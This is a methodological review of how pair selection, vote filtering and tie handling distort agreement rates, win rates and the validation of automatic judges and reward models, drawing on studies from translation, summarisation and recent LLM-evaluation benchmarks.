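Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Efficient Model Selection for Text Generation*, tried to choose prompts that cover the range of ways two models' outputs differ. Their method, DiffUse, turns each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then subtracts one model's embedding from the other's for each prompt, groups similar differences into clusters and picks one prompt from each cluster.

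Prompts on which the models nearly agree produce differences close to zero and tend to fall into one large cluster, which often contains more than half of all prompts. In a study with 20 clusters, this cluster gets one vote in 20. The other votes go to prompts with larger differences, where the model that is better overall wins more often.

This helps DiffUse find the better model but makes it overstate that model's lead, especially with few annotations. Across 666 pairs of models, it needed up to 75% fewer annotations than random selection to pick the winner. Choosing the prompts with the largest output differences did worse than clustering the differences, probably because it favoured unusual prompts. Clustering the prompts instead did not consistently beat random selection.

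Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used no human votes in these tests. They counted an output as better if it scored higher on an automatic comparison with a reference answer. Those scores themselves partly measure textual similarity, so the savings may not carry over to human raters.

### Selecting for many models at once

A study of many models needs prompts that are informative about all of them. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, compared several criteria using human scores of single translations from past WMT competitions. The main criteria were:

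- **Variance:** the models' outputs get very different scores from an automatic metric.
- **Consistency:** the metric ranks the models on this item much as it ranks them on the whole test set.
- **Diversity:** the models' outputs are dissimilar as texts.
- **Item response theory:** a statistical model from educational testing estimates how difficult an item is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones.

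On data from the 2023 WMT competition, selecting items by consistency compared models as accurately as random selection with 71% as many items, and selecting by diversity did so with 77%. Zouhar and colleagues also ran DiffUse on these human scores. Its comparisons matched those from the full test set 92.4% of the time, against 91.6% for random selection and 93.0% for the simpler diversity criterion. This advantage over random selection is much smaller than the 75% saving would suggest.

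The gains were also less reliable on newer data. Over the ten language pairs from 2024, selecting by consistency averaged 90.7%, the same as random selection, and beat random selection on only four pairs. Selecting by diversity averaged 91.2% and beat random selection on eight. The paper recommends variance or consistency when a reliable metric is available and diversity when it isn't, but diversity looks like the safer choice given the 2024 results.

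All of these criteria gave worse estimates of the models' average scores than random selection did. The typical error on the 2023 data was 0.008 with random selection, 0.031 with consistency and 0.036 with diversity. It was largest, at 0.055, when the study picked the most difficult items, meaning those with the lowest automatic scores. Raters also tended to take longer on difficult items, so rating the same number of items can take more work.

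Selecting by metric also means that raters may never see items with a type of error the metric misses. Metrics that only match strings of text, such as BLEU, did no better than random selection. A study that uses a metric to choose prompts should therefore include some randomly chosen ones as a check.

### Chance-based selection and identical outputs

Two methods from 2026 avoid some of these problems by keeping track of what they leave out. *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for prompts that arrive one at a time. For each prompt, the method treats each model's output in turn as the correct answer and calculates how much the other models' scores would vary. The probability that it requests a real annotation rises with this variation and with the remaining uncertainty about which model is best. It then divides each score by that probability, so that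 the prompts it is more likely to select don't dominate the result.

The method needed up to 72% fewer annotations than competing methods in tests on ten datasets with more than 130 models. Here too, the annotations were reference answers and the scores measured similarity to them, so the figure is only weak evidence of how many rater votes the method would save.

In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) don't ask raters to compare identical outputs, because these must get the same score. Their method still counts such pairs in the average, as a difference of zero. To make identical outputs more common, it can draw an output from the old version of a model and reuse it for the new version, with a probability that depends on how likely the new version was to produce it. If it doesn't reuse the output, it draws another from those that the new version is more likely to produce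 than the old version is. Each version still produces every output as often as it normally would.

In tests with automatic judges on updated versions of two small models, this removed 56% and 90% of the scoring that remained after reusing the scores of repeated outputs. The savings should be smaller for unrelated models, which rarely produce identical outputs.

A study with raters can record identical outputs as ties without showing them. If 40% of pairs are identical and the new version wins 70% of votes on the rest, its win rate over all pairs is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%, counting each tie as half a win. Leaving out the identical pairs would give 70%. Recording ties without showing the outputs is safe only for exact matches, because when two outputs differ by a single digit, one may be correct and the other wrong.

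## What happens when only pairs with large differences are kept

Far pairs are quick to judge and raters mostly agree about them, so it is tempting to fill a study with them. This can happen in three ways:

- Researchers match a strong model with a weak one.
- They show only pairs for which a metric or automatic judge predicts a large difference.
- They collect votes on every kind of pair, then discard the pairs that raters found close or disagreed about.

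All three usually raise the agreement rate and move win rates away from 50%. Discarding votes afterwards is the worst because it selects on the outcome, meaning that how raters happened to vote determines which votes count.

### The effect on agreement

Suppose half of a study's pairs have a margin of 0.5, 30% have a margin of 1 and 20% have a margin of 3. By the agreement formula, two raters agree on 53%, 61% and 91% of these pairs respectively, and on 63% of all pairs.

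| Pairs in the study | Votes for the better output | Agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 72% | 63% | 0.26 |
| Margins of 1 and 3 only | 82% | 73% | 0.46 |
| Margin of 3 only | 95% | 91% | 0.82 |

The raters are the same in every row. On a widely used scale, a kappa of 0.26 counts as "fair" agreement and 0.82 as "almost perfect".

This matters most when someone uses the 91% agreement figure to plan another study. At a margin of 0.5, a single vote picks the worse output 38% of the time, and the majority of three votes does so 32% of the time. Someone who saw only the 91% figure could wrongly conclude that one vote per pair is enough.

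### The effect on the win rate

Suppose models A and B answer 1,000 prompts. On 800 of them the models are evenly matched and each wins half the votes. On the other 200, A wins 90% of the votes. A's win rate is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

If the study keeps only the 200 prompts with a clear difference, A's win rate is 90%. That figure correctly describes how often A wins, but only when the two models clearly differ. Someone choosing between them also needs to know that they are evenly matched on four prompts out of five.

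The filter can change the winner. Suppose A still wins 90% of the votes on the 200 clearest prompts, but B wins 65% on the other 800. A's overall win rate is then 46%, so B is the better model on average, but the filtered data favors A. This could happen if A were much better at programming and B slightly better at everything else.

### The same shortcut in psychology

In an extreme-groups design, a psychologist measures a trait in many people and then studies only the high and low scorers. Alfred Binet used one in 1900, when he compared the five most intelligent children in a class of 32 with the six least intelligent. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, reviewed how such designs affect results. Their analysis applies to pairs of outputs if the margin is signed, positive when A's output is better and negative when B's is. Close pairs then fall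 in the middle of the distribution and far pairs at its two ends.

Studying only the people with the lowest and highest scores makes a real relationship easier to detect with the same number of participants, but it also makes correlations look too strong and measurements look too reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. For a hypothetical 15-item questionnaire, Preacher and colleagues calculated a reliability of 0.81 across the whole population, 0.88 for the lowest and highest quarters combined, and 0.35 within either quarter alone. Removing the middle half increased the real differences between people but left the errors about the same size, so reliability rose even though the questionnaire measured people no better. Agreement rises for the same reason when a study removes its close pairs.

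Keeping only pairs with large differences doesn't bias every result. If the relationship between two variables is linear, the raw slope of the line is unbiased even when the middle of the range is missing. Similarly, if the Bradley-Terry formula holds for raters' votes, raters choose the better output 95% of the time at a margin of 3, whether or not the study includes close pairs. Averages over pairs, including win rates and agreement rates, do change. Researchers also can't check whether the formula holds for close pairs if they leave those pairs out, just as they can't check whether a line bends in the middle without data there.

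Preacher and colleagues strongly advise against collecting data on everyone and then dropping the people with middle scores. Dropping them saves no money, since the data already exist, and it usually makes real effects harder to detect than in the full sample.

### Discarding votes after the fact

Dropping disputed pairs has the same drawback and adds another, because the analyst selects pairs by their votes and then studies those same votes. The psychologist at least selects people by one variable and studies a different one.

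Suppose two raters vote on each pair, and the analyst keeps only the pairs on which they agree. Dividing the first term of the agreement formula by the second gives the odds that a surviving verdict favours the better output:

p² / (1 − p)² = e^(2d)

If the better output wins a single vote with odds of e^d, where d is the margin, it wins with odds of e^(2d) among pairs on which two independent raters agree. Keeping only those pairs therefore doubles the apparent margin, and requiring three unanimous votes would triple it. At d = 1, the better output wins 73% of single votes but 88% of the pairs on which two raters agree. The apparent margin grows even if every pair in the study has the same margin, so that there are no closer pairs to remove.

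The filter also keeps many guesses. In the example with 1,000 prompts, two raters will agree by chance on about 400 of the 800 even prompts, and they will agree on about 164 of the other 200. Raters can't detect a difference in quality in 71% of the 564 surviving pairs, so the study reports coincidences as settled preferences. The reported agreement is 100%, but a third rater would agree with the surviving verdicts only 61% of the time. A's win rate comes out at 64%, which is closer to the true 58% than the 90% from keeping only the clear prompts.

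Choosing pairs before the vote may make the sample unrepresentative, but it doesn't bias the votes on each pair.

NVIDIA's preference datasets show how far such filtering can move a published figure. For one of them, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected three to five votes on most pairs. Raters used a six-point scale from −3 (the first output is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers then cleaned the data in stages:

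1. They kept the three votes on each pair that were closest to one another.
2. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three votes still spanned more than two points.
3. They dropped the 22% of the remaining pairs whose average vote rounded to zero.

Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.489 for the raw votes, 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after the third.

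The first step, keeping the three closest of five votes, has an especially large effect on agreement. If raters had only two possible answers, at least three of any five votes would match, so the three kept would agree perfectly even if every rater had answered at random. The effect is weaker with six possible answers, but it works in the same way. Wang and colleagues wanted clean data for training a reward model, and the filtering may well have helped. Still, 0.489 is the better guide to how well two of their raters would agree on a new pair.

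The successor dataset was filtered similarly and has more than 40,000 pairs. Its weighted kappa was 0.890. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to strict recruitment and partly to removing outlying votes and pairs on which raters disagreed widely.

The filter can also affect later research on the same data. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) checked whether strong preferences in this dataset predict how another rater will vote. It held out one rater's vote and compared it with the other raters' votes, using only cases in which the others all preferred the same output. When the average strength of their preferences was at least 2.5, the held-out vote agreed with theirs in all 2,065 cases.

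But the dataset's filter guarantees a result of 100%. The dataset excludes pairs whose votes span more than two points, so if two of the three surviving votes are 2 and 3, the third must be at least 1. Any pair on which the third rater preferred the other output has already been removed. The paper warns that 100% in this test doesn't mean that raters always agree. It also notes that comparing votes with a label made from those same votes gives 100% agreement and isn't an independent check.

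Without filtering, disputed pairs are common. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two experts voted on each of 10,461 pairs. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so dropping those pairs would remove about half the data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters preferred opposite outputs on about 39% of the pairs, not counting those with only slight preferences or ties. The weighted kappa was 0.268. Some of these disputes come from differences in taste, and a developer whose users have different tastes needs to know about them.

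Some deletions improve the data, such as removing careless work. In the original *HelpSteer2* (2024), raters scored one output at a time, and at least two people reviewed every annotation. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after these reviews and other quality checks, and some of that rise may come from removing careless work. The safest rule is to remove votes only for reasons that don't depend on which output they favour, such as a failed attention check or a rater voting before the outputs had loaded.

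### Matching strong models with weak ones

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) measured how agreement changes with the choice of models. Five experts compared research reports from six AI systems that answer computer science questions by searching the literature. An expert took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports on the same question. Each set of three reports contains three pairs, so the 200 questions produced 600 pairs, and two experts judged each pair. An automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also scored every report on its content and citations.

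| Systems compared | Agreement between two experts | Agreement between expert and judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two most distinct in quality | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| Three most distinct | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |

Comparing only the two most distinct systems would suggest that the judge matches an expert better than another expert does. Comparing only the two best systems, with the same experts, judge and instructions, would suggest that the judge does much worse than another expert.

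If the six systems appeared equally often, each pair of systems has only about 40 judgements. The gap between 73.1% and 55.3% is then less than two standard errors, so the difference in how often experts agreed could be partly luck. The judge's fall of 40 points is too large to be explained by luck. Hwang and colleagues also used the experts' own rankings to identify the most distinct systems, so lucky wins may have made those systems look further apart than they are.

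Ties affect all these figures. Experts could tie two reports by giving them the same medal, and if one expert called a tie while the other named a winner, that counted as a disagreement. Reports of similar quality probably produce more ties, and so more of these disagreements. The judge gave numerical scores, so Hwang and colleagues treated small differences as ties, with a cut-off chosen to make the judge tie about as often as the experts. With three equally common verdicts, random guessing would match a third of the time, so the judge's 43.4% is low but better than chance.

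Hwang and colleagues report that giving half credit when only one expert called a tie would raise agreement between experts from 55.0% to 82.9%. Half credit can't raise it that much, because even applied to all of the remaining 45% of pairs, it would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. Full credit could produce 82.9%, and if it did, the experts named opposite winners on only 17% of pairs and mostly disagreed about whether to call a tie.

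In Chatbot Arena's 2024 check of its votes, visitors agreed with experts no more often when the gap in strength between the two models was larger. Chiang and colleagues asked experts to vote again on pairs that visitors had already judged, in which GPT-4-Turbo faced either Llama-2-13b-chat or the somewhat stronger GPT-3.5-Turbo. Visitors agreed with the two experts on 72.8% and 77.8% of the Llama pairs, and on 73.8% and 83.1% of the GPT-3.5-Turbo pairs. The two experts did agree with each other more often on the Llama pairs.

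This is a weak test because GPT-4-Turbo beat the two opponents at similar rates, winning 81.2% of visitors' votes against Llama and 76.3% against GPT-3.5-Turbo. If every pair had the margin implied by those win rates, agreement would be 69% and 64%, a difference of about 6 points. Even with 160 pairs for each opponent, the standard error of that difference would be about 5 points.

The result may also have a real cause. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the extra disagreement between visitors and experts to visitors making mistakes or missing factual errors. Experts checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair. A fluent output with a serious error can therefore lose clearly among experts but only narrowly among visitors. Because the size of the difference depends on who is voting, a weaker opponent doesn't guarantee easier pairs for every kind of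 rater.

An extreme opponent causes a different problem when the aim is to rank many models. Many benchmarks save money by comparing every model with one fixed opponent, called an anchor. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 anchors on 750 prompts, with automatic judges instead of raters. The strongest model in the set, o3, beat all the others on about 500 prompts. Because the other 21 models all lost to o3 on those prompts, the results give little information about how they compare with each other.

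With o3, a very strong model, as the anchor, the ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from matching every model against every other, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.96 with Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. Llama 4 Maverick, a very weak model, was nearly as bad an anchor as o3, with a correlation of 0.83.

### Choosing pairs by a predicted gap

*ReFigBench* (2026) shows how strongly agreement depends on a predicted gap. Ten combinations of model, software and workflow redrew scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. GPT-5.4 scored each slide out of 100, and raters voted on pairs of slides without knowing which combination had made them. The table covers the 2,990 votes in which the rater picked a winner.

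| Gap between the two scores | Votes | Rater chose the slide with the higher score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 2 points | 306 | 46.7% |
| 2 to 5 points | 610 | 58.2% |
| 5 to 10 points | 816 | 70.2% |
| 10 points or more | 1,258 | 87.0% |

Across all these votes, the judge agreed with raters 72.4% of the time. A study that showed only pairs with a gap of at least 10 points would have reported 87.0% agreement.

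Even the 72.4% figure excludes some difficult cases, because it leaves out ties, which made up 30% of the 4,270 votes. When ties were included as a third verdict, the judge matched raters only 51% to 53% of the time, depending on how small a gap counted as a tie.

The predicted gaps in the pairs that are kept also tend to be larger than the real ones. Every score reflects both quality and noise, and the pairs with the largest measured gaps tend to be those where noise widened the gap. If the same outputs are scored again, the average gap will shrink, an effect known as regression to the mean.

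The amount of shrinkage depends on how noisy the score is. When GPT-5.4 scored the same slide three times, the scores typically had a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points, so the gap between two slides had one of about 5. Suppose the true gaps between slides average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. For pairs with the same measured gap, the average true gap is then

measured gap × 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8 × measured gap

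A measured gap of 10 points corresponds to a true gap of 8 on average. Averaging three scores for each slide would cut the noise and raise that average to 9.2. The real data fit this pattern, with 1,258 votes on pairs at least 10 points apart by the first set of scores and 1,090 by the average of three sets.

Some of this effect remains even when the measure is accurate. In a simulation by Preacher and colleagues, two rounds of the same test had a correlation of 0.9, but 24% of the people who scored in the top or bottom quarter in the first round scored in the middle half in the second.

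Using the same measurement both to choose pairs and to report results can bias the results of votes on pairs. Suppose two models are equally good, and a pilot collects one vote on each of 1,000 prompts. Model A will win about 500 of them by luck. If the researchers keep only those 500 prompts and collect one new vote on each, A will have won 100% of the pilot votes but will win only about 50% of the new ones. Combining the two sets would give A about 75% of the votes. Researchers can avoid this by excluding the pilot votes from the results. Likewise, if they use an automatic judge's scores to choose pairs, they should score the outputs again before reporting how large the gaps are.

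### Quality, length and format change together

A strong model's output often differs from a weak model's in several ways at once. It may be more accurate, longer and better formatted. When all of these differences favour the same output, a vote for it doesn't show which of them the rater cared about.

Suppose a rater always votes for the longer output. This rater is right whenever the better output is also the longer one, which might be 95% of the time in far pairs but only 55% in close pairs. Two such raters would also always agree with each other, so a study with only far pairs would make them look excellent.

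Choosing pairs whose outputs look very different can make this worse, because a high score on Ghosh and colleagues' Separability measure can come partly from a difference in length.

A study that only matched strong models with weak ones could easily have missed a conflict between appearance and usefulness that appears in *ReFigBench*. Each model could make its slides directly or through a more specialised workflow. Raters, who saw only images of the slides, preferred the specialised workflow in four out of five comparisons. But its slides were harder to edit, because between 92% and 100% of them had no working connectors between shapes, compared with 6% to 14% of the slides made directly. The automatic judge, which also checked whether slides were editable, favoured the direct version in two of the four cases. It agreed with raters on 65.1% of votes when the two slides differed only in workflow,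 and on 75.3% when they came from different models or software.

Giving all outputs the same format removes one of these differences but can create another. Hwang and colleagues converted every report to a single format so that experts wouldn't favour a system for its style. The judge ranked reports from one system, Elicit, second out of six, while the experts ranked them fifth. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the conversion made Elicit's reports less appealing. When Elicit was excluded, agreement between the experts and the judge rose from 51.6% to 58.9%.

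Keeping only pairs with large differences can also hide position bias. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the output shown second won 41.6% of pairs and the one shown first won 36.5%. Most of this 5.1-point gap came from slight preferences, which favored the second output in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%. Raters may have favored the second position, or stronger models may have appeared there more often. A study without close pairs would have missed most of the gap, whatever its cause.

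### When far pairs are the right choice

Pairs with large differences are good for screening raters because a careful rater seldom gets them wrong. Suppose a test has ten pairs with a margin of 3, and a rater passes by choosing the better output in at least eight. A careful rater will pass 99% of the time, and a rater who guesses will pass 5% of the time. If the margin were 0.5, the careful rater would pass only 21% of the time. The test is short, but passing it shows only that a rater is paying attention and has roughly the expected standards, not that the rater can detect small differences.

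Clear examples are also useful for training raters, because a trainer can explain why one output is better without defending a matter of taste. The human evaluation in *DARC* (2026), a paper on generating text when people disagree, began with a short training module. Raters then scored a shared set of examples and received feedback on how to interpret the instructions. The main task also included attention checks and items with known answers. Pairs with large differences suit both training and these checks.

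Before a release, developers can also use pairs with large differences to check whether a new version of a model has become much worse, which takes only a very small study. According to Don-Yehiya and colleagues, 23 votes that name a winner give an 80% chance of detecting that one model wins 75% of such votes, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Detecting a 55% win rate takes 617 votes.

Rare failures are another reason to look for large differences. If 1% of a new version's outputs are badly broken, a random sample of 100 pairs has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Raters could find many more in the 100 pairs with the largest predicted drop in quality, if the metric can detect that kind of failure. Broken outputs will be much more common in those 100 pairs than in what users would see, so the team still needs a random sample to estimate how common the failure is.

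Preacher and colleagues accept extreme groups for pilot studies and for finding out whether an effect exists and in which direction, but not for estimating its size. In pairwise comparisons, even the direction can be wrong, because a model that wins most of the pairs with large differences can still lose overall if the pairs with small differences favour its opponent.

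## Testing automatic judges on selected pairs

An automatic judge's rate of agreement with raters depends on the pairs in the test, and a poor judge can score very well on easy pairs. Suppose judge A always picks the better output, while judge B always picks it when the margin is 3 but guesses when the margin is smaller. The table shows how often each would match one rater's vote. The bottom row uses the mix from the previous section, with 50% of pairs at a margin of 0.5, 30% at 1 and 20% at 3.

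| Pairs | Two raters agree | Judge A matches a rater | Judge B matches a rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Margin of 0.5 | 53% | 62% | 50% |
| Margin of 1 | 61% | 73% | 50% |
| Margin of 3 | 91% | 95% | 95% |
| Full mix | 63% | 72% | 59% |

The two judges score the same on far pairs, although judge B is useless for comparing two similar models. Even on the full mix, judge B scores within four points of the agreement between two raters, so a paper could describe it as nearly as good as a person.

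Judge A never makes a mistake, but it matches only 62% of votes at a margin of 0.5 because the votes are noisy. It still matches raters more often than they match each other, because when two raters are compared, both votes are noisy. This may partly explain why GPT-4 agreed with raters more often than raters agreed with each other on MT-bench (85% against 81%). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports that when a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's verdict. Raters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

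### Early evidence from translation and summarisation

Translation researchers ran into this problem before language models were used as judges. WMT ranked automatic metrics by Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship between a metric's scores and human scores for the competing systems is to a straight line. In 2019 the leading metrics had correlations of around 0.9 across all systems, but the correlations were much lower, and sometimes negative, when only the few best systems were compared.

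Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found that systems much better or worse than the rest (outliers) had inflated many of the high correlations. Two of the 22 English–German translation systems were outliers.

| Metric | Correlation, all 22 systems | Correlation without the two outliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

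YiSi-1 compares a translation's meaning with a human reference translation, while YiSi-2 compares it with the source sentence. YiSi-2 correctly gave a low score to the most extreme outlier, which alone was almost enough to produce a correlation of 0.92 with human scores. Among the other 20 systems, its scores had no relation to the human ones.

Removing outliers can also raise a correlation. For Gujarati–English, most metrics scored an outlier too highly, and BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 without it. Reporting only the 0.97 would hide a serious error, so a study should give both figures.

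Mathur and colleagues moved a window of four or eight systems along the ranking, from worst to best, and found no consistent trend in the metrics' correlations as system quality rose. Small groups of similar systems gave unstable results at every quality level.

People mostly use metrics to choose between two systems, so the team also checked 1,362 pairs of systems. Among pairs whose BLEU scores differed significantly but by less than 3 points, more than half had no significant difference in human scores. For BLEU differences of 3 to 5 points, this was true of about a quarter of pairs. Most papers at the time reported BLEU differences of 1 to 2 points.

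Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, recalculated correlations using only pairs of summarisation systems with similar metric scores. On a dataset with 16 systems, Kendall's tau between BERTScore and human scores was 0.77 for all pairs and 0.42 for the fifth with the closest BERTScore values. If there were no ties, BERTScore ordered about 88% of all pairs the same way as the human scores, but only 71% of the closest pairs.

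ROUGE, which counts word sequences shared with a reference summary, had a correlation of 0.45 on all pairs of systems. On pairs within half a point of each other, which was the average improvement that recent papers had reported, the correlation was 0.08, equivalent to ordering 54% of the pairs correctly.

The closest fifth contained only 24 pairs of systems, so these estimates are rough. Deutsch and colleagues also warn that there may be too few human judgements to tell similar systems apart, in which case some of the errors are in the human judgements. They recommend collecting votes directly on similar systems and reporting correlations for several sizes of gap between systems.

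In 2023, GPT-4 was a far better judge than BLEU or ROUGE, but its agreement with MT-bench raters fell from nearly 100% to 70% as the models became more evenly matched. More recent judges, including those in *ReFigBench* and in the study by Hwang and colleagues, also did much worse on close comparisons.

### Benchmarks with easy pairs and subtle pairs

Several benchmarks test judges and reward models on pairs with a known better output. RewardBench (2024) includes many chat pairs that match a strong model's answer with a much weaker one. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes RewardBench scores as close to saturation. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), however, a small judge called Rubric-RM-4B scored 95% on one of RewardBench's four parts but only 67% on another.

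RM-Bench tests whether style can mislead a judge. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a better and a worse answer, and each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. On easy pairs the better answer has the more elaborate style. On normal pairs the styles match, and on hard pairs the worse answer has the more elaborate one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores for many reward models, including these:

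| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The first two models are equally accurate when style doesn't matter. Skywork is 8 points more accurate on easy pairs, but Nemotron leads by 14 points on hard ones. Skywork's 42.1% accuracy on hard pairs is worse than guessing because the model often chooses by style instead of content.

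Easy pairs can make an improvement look like a decline. *Patterning in Practice* also tested a way of reducing such biases during training. Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 52.6%, while accuracy on easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 82.0%, presumably because the model could no longer rely on style.

Newer judges are less sensitive to style. On a sample of 500 prompts, the judge in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) scored 8.8 points lower on hard pairs than on normal ones. The drop was about 30 points for the older Skywork model and 16 for the newer one.

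JudgeBench contains 620 pairs, 350 written by GPT-4o and 270 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both outputs in a pair come from the same model, but only one is correct. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) explains that the benchmark emphasises factual and logical correctness over subjective preference.

None of these benchmarks is close to guessing level any more, according to the June 2026 comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026).

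| Benchmark | Task | Score from guessing | High score in June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RM-Bench | Pick the better of two | 50% | 92.8% |
| JudgeBench | Pick the correct one of two | 50% | 85.2% |
| RewardBench 2 | Mainly pick the best of four | 25% | 85.0% |

Scores on JudgeBench have changed the most. As recently as March 2026, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* called the benchmark highly challenging and reported scores of about 64% for GPT-4o and the top reward models. Stronger general-purpose models have come out since June, so the table probably understates what judges can now do.

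RewardBench 2 looks much harder than RewardBench, but part of the difference comes from its format, because a judge has to pick the best of four outputs instead of the better of two. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Rubric-RM-4B scored 78.7% on the old benchmark and 56.5% on the new one. If a judge has a 78.7% chance of preferring the best output to each of three rivals, and the three comparisons are independent, it will pick the best of four 0.787³ = 49% of the time, which is less than the actual score. The comparisons aren't really independent, because a judge that underrates the best output may prefer all three rivals to it, but the drop in score is no evidence that the new outputs are harder to tell apart.

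A subtle pair is also different from a close pair. If two solutions to a maths problem differ in a single sign, the difference is hard to spot, but one solution is much better than the other. A perfect judge could score 100% on such pairs, so they are a good test of whether a judge can find errors. They are of little use for predicting whether it would match people's votes on two accurate, well-written essays, where raters themselves disagree.

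### How dropping ties raises the score

Excluding ties makes a validation study easier, because close pairs produce many of the ties. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to compare safety-trained models with versions that had lost their safety training, in six languages. To check the judge, the researchers asked one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese to vote on about 100 pairs.

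| Language | Agreement, all pairs | Kappa, all pairs | Pairs left after dropping ties | Agreement without ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 77.6% | 0.657 | 57 of 98 | 93.0% |
| Korean | 76.5% | 0.627 | 74 of 98 | 87.8% |
| Chinese | 77.1% | 0.646 | 67 of 96 | 89.6% |

The exclusion removed 94 of the 292 pairs, nearly a third. On those 94, the judge and the rater both called a tie in 47 cases, and only one of them did in the other 47. The judge looks best in English, where the exclusion removed the most pairs, although the three languages are within about a point of each other when ties count. (With samples this small, the gap between English and Korean could also be chance.)

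The judge and the rater chose opposite winners in 20 of the 67 disagreements, which contradicts Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that the two disagree only about whether a pair is a tie or a win. They also say that both sides favoured the same output in the other 47, but in each of those one side voted for a tie, which doesn't favour either output. Each language had only one rater, so nobody knows whether two people would have agreed more or less often than 77% of the time.

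Each judge's own ties also affect which pairs remain in its test. In the 2023 Arena data from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4 matched people's votes 64% of the time and GPT-3.5 54%. With ties excluded, GPT-4 matched 87% of votes on 1,944 pairs and GPT-3.5 matched 83% on 1,567, so the gap shrank from ten points to four. The researchers counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when they swapped the order of the outputs, so GPT-3.5's inconsistency helped remove pairs from its test.

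This can reverse a ranking of judges. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. Human assessors had already given the two passages different grades. The models saw each pair in both orders and had to pick one passage each time. If a model's two answers contradicted each other, the result counted as a tie.

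| Judge, on 2019 data | Correct, ties counted as errors | Ties | Correct, ties dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.6% | 32.0% | 84.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 50.6% | 45.4% | 92.7% |

Llama is the best of the four judges when ties count as errors and the worst when ties are dropped, while Qwen goes from nearly last to first. If each tie earns half credit, the average result of a coin toss, Llama scores 73.6% and Qwen 73.3%. Yu and colleagues found more ties when the passages were closer in relevance, but the judges tied in nearly a third of cases even when comparing the best passages with irrelevant ones.

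Ties don't explain all disagreement. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. On the other 57, the automatic judge matched them only 72% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 82%. Leaving out ties also raises agreement between two automatic judges. For three pairs of judges in *MindTailor* (2026), it rose from 66%, 71% and 76% to 82%, 86% and 91%.

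### Why VideoJudge's adjacent ratings were easy to tell apart

In *VideoJudge*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to build a test from difficult pairs of outputs that answered questions about videos. The outputs had ratings from 1 to 5, and the test used 250 pairs with one output rated 2 and the other rated 3, because their models confused these ratings most often. Two raters still agreed on 94.8% of the pairs (kappa 0.895). If every pair had the same margin, the agreement formula would put that margin at about 3.6, which makes these far pairs.

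This is probably because of how the team produced the outputs. They gave a language model a good answer and had it write worse versions for ratings 4 to 1. They defined a 3 as partly correct and conveying the general idea, and a 2 as seriously flawed and only loosely related to the task or the video. A second model then rated each version, and the team kept only those whose rating matched the intended one. Versions that fell between a 2 and a 3 were therefore likely to be rewritten or discarded. In one example, the worse output describes a couple "moving around" at what "seems like a party" and includes a complaint that it's hard to see what is happening, while the better one describes them as dancing.

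Raters also had a detailed written description of each video, which made errors easier to find. Both raters rejected the intended better output in 11 pairs. If they had made mistakes independently, at their individual error rates of 7.6% and 6.4%, they would both have been wrong on the same pair about once in 250 pairs, so the intended ratings were probably wrong in most of these cases.

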